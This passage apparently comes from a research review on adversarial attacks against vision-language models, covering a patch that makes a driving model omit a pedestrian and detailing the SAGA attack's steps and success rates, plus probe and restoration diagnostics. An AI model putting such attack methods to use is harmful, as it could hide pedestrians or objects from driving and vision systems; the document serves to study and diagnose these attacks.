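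Viewers should also see the clips as they would appear in use. Many classifiers in these studies take frames of only 112 by 112 pixels. When these frames are enlarged to fill a screen, they are so blurred that viewers may overlook a patch they would see at full resolution, or fail to recognise the action even without a patch. For a roadside billboard, researchers should show the footage at driving speed and ask viewers what the car should do.

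## Failing to register an object and failing to mention it

The patch at the simulated crosswalk made the driving model Dolphins mention the pedestrian much less often, but this result measures only what the model wrote. When it didn't mention the pedestrian, it may have had no information about anyone on the road, or it may have had the information and written about something else. A better vision encoder would help only in the first case.

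If the sampler picked a frame that shows the pedestrian, the omission has three possible causes:

- The encoder lost the pedestrian, so its features no longer distinguish this street from an empty one.
- The encoder's features contained the pedestrian, but token compression discarded them. Zhu and colleagues found that this can happen to localised content even when it is present in every sampled frame.
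- The language model received the information and left it out.

All three can lead to the same caption, such as "A car approaches a crosswalk". Any score computed from the caption, such as a keyword count, BLEU or a cosine similarity, is then also the same.

Models also leave things out when nobody attacks them. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) had five models list every visible part of an object in a still image, and in 10% to 14% of cases they omitted a part that was present. A mention doesn't prove that the model registered anything, either. After the researchers edited the part out of the picture, the models still listed it in 20% to 49% of cases. In *NOBODY Was There* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a person in 58.1% of its captions for pictures without one, compared with 12.5% of captions written by people.

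Four kinds of test look past the caption. Most of the evidence about them comes from still images, often without any attack.

### Asking the model directly

When a caption doesn't mention a pedestrian, a researcher can ask the model, "Is there a pedestrian on the road?" If the answers are reliable, the information survived the encoder and compression, and the language model left it out of the caption.

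Checking reliability requires two versions of each patched clip, one with the pedestrian and one with the pedestrian edited out. If the model answers "yes" for 70% of the clips with a pedestrian and 65% of those without, its answers contain almost no information about the pedestrian, even though the 70% looks good on its own.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* that correct answers can be misleading. They blurred pictures in seven steps until no outlines were recognisable. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, about half of the answers never changed. Of these, 93.3% were correct, although accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A model would produce similar numbers if it answered "no" whenever it couldn't make out the picture. If "no" is correct for half of the questions, about half of its answers would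 stay the same and be as accurate as before, while overall accuracy would fall to about 50%.

The question can also change the visual features it is meant to test. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to tell from an object's visual features whether the text before the picture referred to that object. Their accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle and late layers, but stayed at chance with control texts. Putting the question after the video avoids this in most current models, because their visual tokens cannot attend to later text. Even then, a correct "yes" shows only that the model can find the pedestrian when told what to look for. The model may not have used that information when it wrote the caption.

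A wrong "no" is just as ambiguous, because the language model may fail to use the information for the question as well.

### Training a classifier on the features

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features. For the pedestrian, they would collect features h from many clips with and without one, then fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(pedestrian) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

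comes close to 1 for clips with a pedestrian and 0 for the others. With one probe for each stage, the results on new patched clips suggest where the information was lost.

| Probe after the encoder | Probe after compression | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The encoder lost the pedestrian |
| Succeeds | Fails | Compression discarded the pedestrian |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The language model left the pedestrian out |

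*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design, comparing models' answers with probes on the encoder, the connection to the language model and the language model's output. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six visual tasks. The models often did no better than guessing, although probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder on its own. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual features.

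In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models encode the right answer but give a wrong one. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 pictures. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the features at the object's location favoured the right word, such as "red", over the alternatives. The features favoured the right word in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

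A probe can also find evidence where there is none, so they calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (share without detected evidence) / (same share after adding noise to the object)

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise over the object (1 − 15.6/69 ≈ 0.775). The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds assume that the probe recognises truly missing evidence at least as often as it reports missing evidence under noise. In a further test, increasing the language model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the distinction but shows that the probe's classifications are far from certain.

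These errors occurred without an attack. A patch optimised against the encoder could remove information that the encoder would preserve from a normal picture, so the percentages don't apply to attacks.

A probe can fail even when the model encodes the information. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), probes trained on about 80 objects did poorly at counting by colour. With more training data, a probe got the exact counts right 77.0% of the time for one model. The dominant colour based on these counts was correct for 83.3% of objects, compared with 18.0% when the model answered directly. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) adds that averaging the image tokens before training a probe may dilute local details, which would matter for a distant pedestrian who fills 10 of 3,000 tokens.

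A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. It may learn to recognise crosswalks if most training clips with a crosswalk also show a pedestrian, or the patch if it appears only in clips with pedestrians. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a probe on Qwen2.5-VL that could tell with 94% accuracy whether the right answer to a question was "above" or "below". But the model's own answers were no more accurate with the picture (59%) than with a grey rectangle in its place (60%). They conclude that the probe had picked up the model's tendency to answer "above". Repeating the test with a blank video would expose a similar tendency to report pedestrians.

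A model may contain information about a picture that has no effect on its answer. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) marked a shape in one picture and had Qwen3-VL-8B choose its exact copy from four shapes in another. The model was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe on the position from which the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. Yet when Zhang removed or amplified the signal that the probe used, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. A different probe, which received the locations of the shapes, was right every time, but this shows only that the copies were identical. A probe for detecting pedestrians has a similar advantage over the model if it is given the location to check.

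When the task was to match corresponding parts of different real objects, the information was lost earlier. The model and the probe at the answer position were both right about 43% of the time, and a probe on the visual tokens scored about 16 points higher. "The language model left it out" can therefore mean either that the information never reached the position where the model forms its answer, or that it got there and had no effect.

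Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and selected 83 cases in which this barely changed Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the blurred pictures from the clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top-ranked first token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would give the probes 50% accuracy. The probes may also have detected the blur without recognising the object.

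### Feature distances and SAGA

Another test measures how far an attack moves the features:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the clean and attacked features

If no token's features changed, the encoder cannot have caused the omission. A large distance shows that something changed but not what, since a change in lighting can also move the features while the pedestrian remains recognisable. A small average distance can hide the loss of a pedestrian who fills only a few tokens. Summary embeddings pose a further problem because, as *VEAttack* (2025) points out, vision-language models typically read the features of individual squares, and changing the encoder's summary of the whole picture affects these features less than changing them directly.

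*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tested whether such distances predict success. Its attack, SAGA, adds noise to still images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. It alters one region at a time, but the regions together can cover much of the image, so the result is not an adversarial patch.

SAGA first has Qwen3-VL-8B caption the clean picture and records the attention from the caption's words to each part of the picture. It then runs ten stages, the first limited to the tenth of the picture with the most attention, the second to the top two tenths, and so on. Each stage selects up to three regions, and the attack uses about 10 of its 300 steps on each region. At every step, it takes a random crop from the region and changes the pixels to increase the similarity between the embeddings of the crop and the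 target text, averaged over three CLIP models. SAGA needs no access to the model it attacks.

The attack counted as successful if the language model gpt-oss-20b scored the caption above 0.5 for similarity to the target. On 1,000 pictures and 14 models, the success rate ranged from 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 67% for GPT-4.1 and LLaVA-1.5. The attack also lowered the average accuracy of four models on 100 questions about pictures from 71.3% to 44.3%, but this drop doesn't show at which stage the information was lost.

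For three attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study compared the similarity score of the model's caption with the distance between the CLIP embeddings of the clean and attacked pictures.

| Attack | Average distance | Correlation with similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.492 | 0.041 |
| FOA-Attack | 0.496 | 0.055 |
| SAGA | 0.485 | 0.118 |

SAGA moved the features least on average and had the highest success rate, 49% compared with 36% and 35% for the other two attacks. The correlation of 0.118 between how far SAGA moved the features and the scores is probably not due to chance, but the distance accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in the scores (0.118²). The correlations for the other two attacks could be zero.

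### Could a narrow range explain the low correlation?

A correlation can be low because one of the quantities hardly varies. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but would predict it poorly among adults who are all between 175 and 177 centimetres tall. The correlation here may be low for the same reason, since all three attacks used the same limit on pixel changes, number of steps and CLIP models.

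If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, the correlation over a range with k times the spread would be

r_wide = k × r / √(1 + r² × (k² − 1))

| Spread of distances | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| As in the SAGA test | 0.12 |
| Twice as large | 0.23 |
| Three times as large | 0.34 |
| Five times as large | 0.51 |

The study reports only average distances, so the width of the range is unknown. The three averages are close together, but the distances for individual pictures could still vary widely. If the standard deviation was 0.05, a fivefold increase would bring it to 0.25, which requires distances scattered over most of the range from 0 to 1. If it was 0.15, a narrow range can explain very little. Running SAGA with several limits on the noise would produce a wider range. But a higher correlation in that test would be hard to interpret, because stronger noise could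 raise both the distance and the success rate without one causing the other.

There are other good reasons to expect a low correlation. The distance is the same whether features move towards the target or equally far in another direction. The similarity of the attacked picture to the target text would probably be a better predictor, but the study doesn't report this correlation. The study also measured the distance in a CLIP model, not in Gemini's own encoder, which outsiders cannot inspect.

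The language model can also weaken or strengthen what the vision encoder passes on. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, impaired the processing in three models' vision encoders and found that the language models could largely make up for it. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examined 200 attacked still images layer by layer. The language model amplified the corrupted signal when the attack worked and suppressed it when the attack failed.

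Errors by the judge lower the correlation too, and the choice of judge had a large effect on SAGA's success rates:

| Model under attack | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 35.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 32.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63% | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 28.7% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 47.2% | 38.5% |
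| Average | 51% | 39% | 32% |

All three judges used a threshold of 0.5. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 72% at a threshold of 0.3 and 19% at 0.8. If one judge is only stricter by a constant amount, its success rates fall but the correlation stays the same. But the correlation could change if the judges disagree about which captions match, and the study reports it for only one set of scores.

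None of this measures whether a caption omits an object. A caption can resemble the target and still mention an object from the original picture, or it can omit the object without including anything the attacker wanted.

### Why attention heatmaps are weak evidence

Researchers often illustrate an attack with a heatmap of the squares that receive the most attention. If the pedestrian is bright on the map before the attack and dark afterwards, it is tempting to conclude that the model no longer registers the pedestrian. But attention produces a weighted sum,

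output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_N v_N

and the heatmap shows only the weights a. It doesn't show the features v, which may no longer distinguish a pedestrian from the road, or whether later layers use the result.

The encoder also mixes information between squares, so a square's features don't describe that square alone. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the visual tokens with the strongest effect on an answer often lie outside the object in question. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that models also store information about the whole picture in the tokens of the prompt. A model could therefore use information about the pedestrian from these tokens while the heatmap of the picture stays dark.

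Attention helps show whether a model has located an object. In Veikherman and colleagues' experiments, a classifier based on attention distinguished an object's region from the rest of the picture almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 and 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. For the object's colour, material or shape, the scores were only 0.67 to 0.83. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report a disconnect between where models attend and whether their answers are correct.

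Control experiments suggest that SAGA's success depends only partly on its attention heatmap. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA succeeded in 49% of cases when it attacked the regions that received the most attention, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with those that received the least. The best rival method reached 36%, so SAGA kept about 10 of its 13 points of advantage even when it attacked the least attended regions. The order of the regions mattered more. Reversing it lowered the average success rate on four models from 49% to 40%. But SAGA's order also runs from small regions to large ones, so size may matter as much as attention.

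An attack can also change the heatmap itself. When the researchers attacked only the tenth of the picture that received the most attention, the average attention there fell by half. But earlier layers may already have passed on the information the model needed from that region.

### Restoring the clean features

In a restoration test, researchers save the model's features from a run on the clean clip and use them to replace the features at one stage of a run on the attacked clip. If the caption then mentions a pedestrian it had left out, something in the replaced features caused the omission.

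Replacing everything at one stage proves nothing. If the language model receives all the visual tokens of the clean clip, it will write the clean caption, because it has no other access to the video. Useful tests replace only a part:

| What the researcher changes | If the pedestrian returns |
|---|---|
| Clean features for the pedestrian's squares | The attack had damaged these features |
| Clean features for the patch's squares | The rest still contained the pedestrian, and the patch's tokens kept the language model from using it |
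| No compression, attacked features otherwise unchanged | Compression had discarded the pedestrian |

The encoder mixes information between squares, so clean features from the patch's squares may contain traces of the pedestrian. Restoring the same squares from a clean recording of the empty road would test this. If the model then mentions a pedestrian, that information should have come from the other squares.

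Zhou and colleagues used a similar method on 197 pairs of still images, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe on a middle layer assigned most of the probability to the correct number. The researchers then ran the model on the normal picture and, one layer at a time, replaced its state at the last position of the prompt with the state from the edited picture. In the middle layers, this hardly moved the answer towards the edited number. At layer 27, the effect on the model's raw scores rose from 0.067 to 0.223, mostly because of that layer's attention step.

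The small effect in the middle layers does not show that the information there was useless, because the researchers replaced the state at only one position and later layers could still receive information about the normal picture from all the others. Restoring only the pedestrian's squares can fail for the same reason if the information that matters is elsewhere.

Amplifying a signal inside a model can also appear to recover unused knowledge when it has only made a certain answer more likely. Liao and colleagues amplified the "above or below" signal inside Qwen2.5-VL and raised its accuracy from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by 19 points when a grey rectangle replaced the picture.

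Mixing clean and attacked features creates combinations that were absent from the model's training, and these can have effects of their own. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effect of changing an equally large but unrelated part. In *Seen but Unsaid*, disrupting the 16 to 32 attention heads that compare two pictures lowered accuracy at matching identical shapes or points by 15 to 32 percentage points, while disrupting the same number of other heads lowered it by at most 7.
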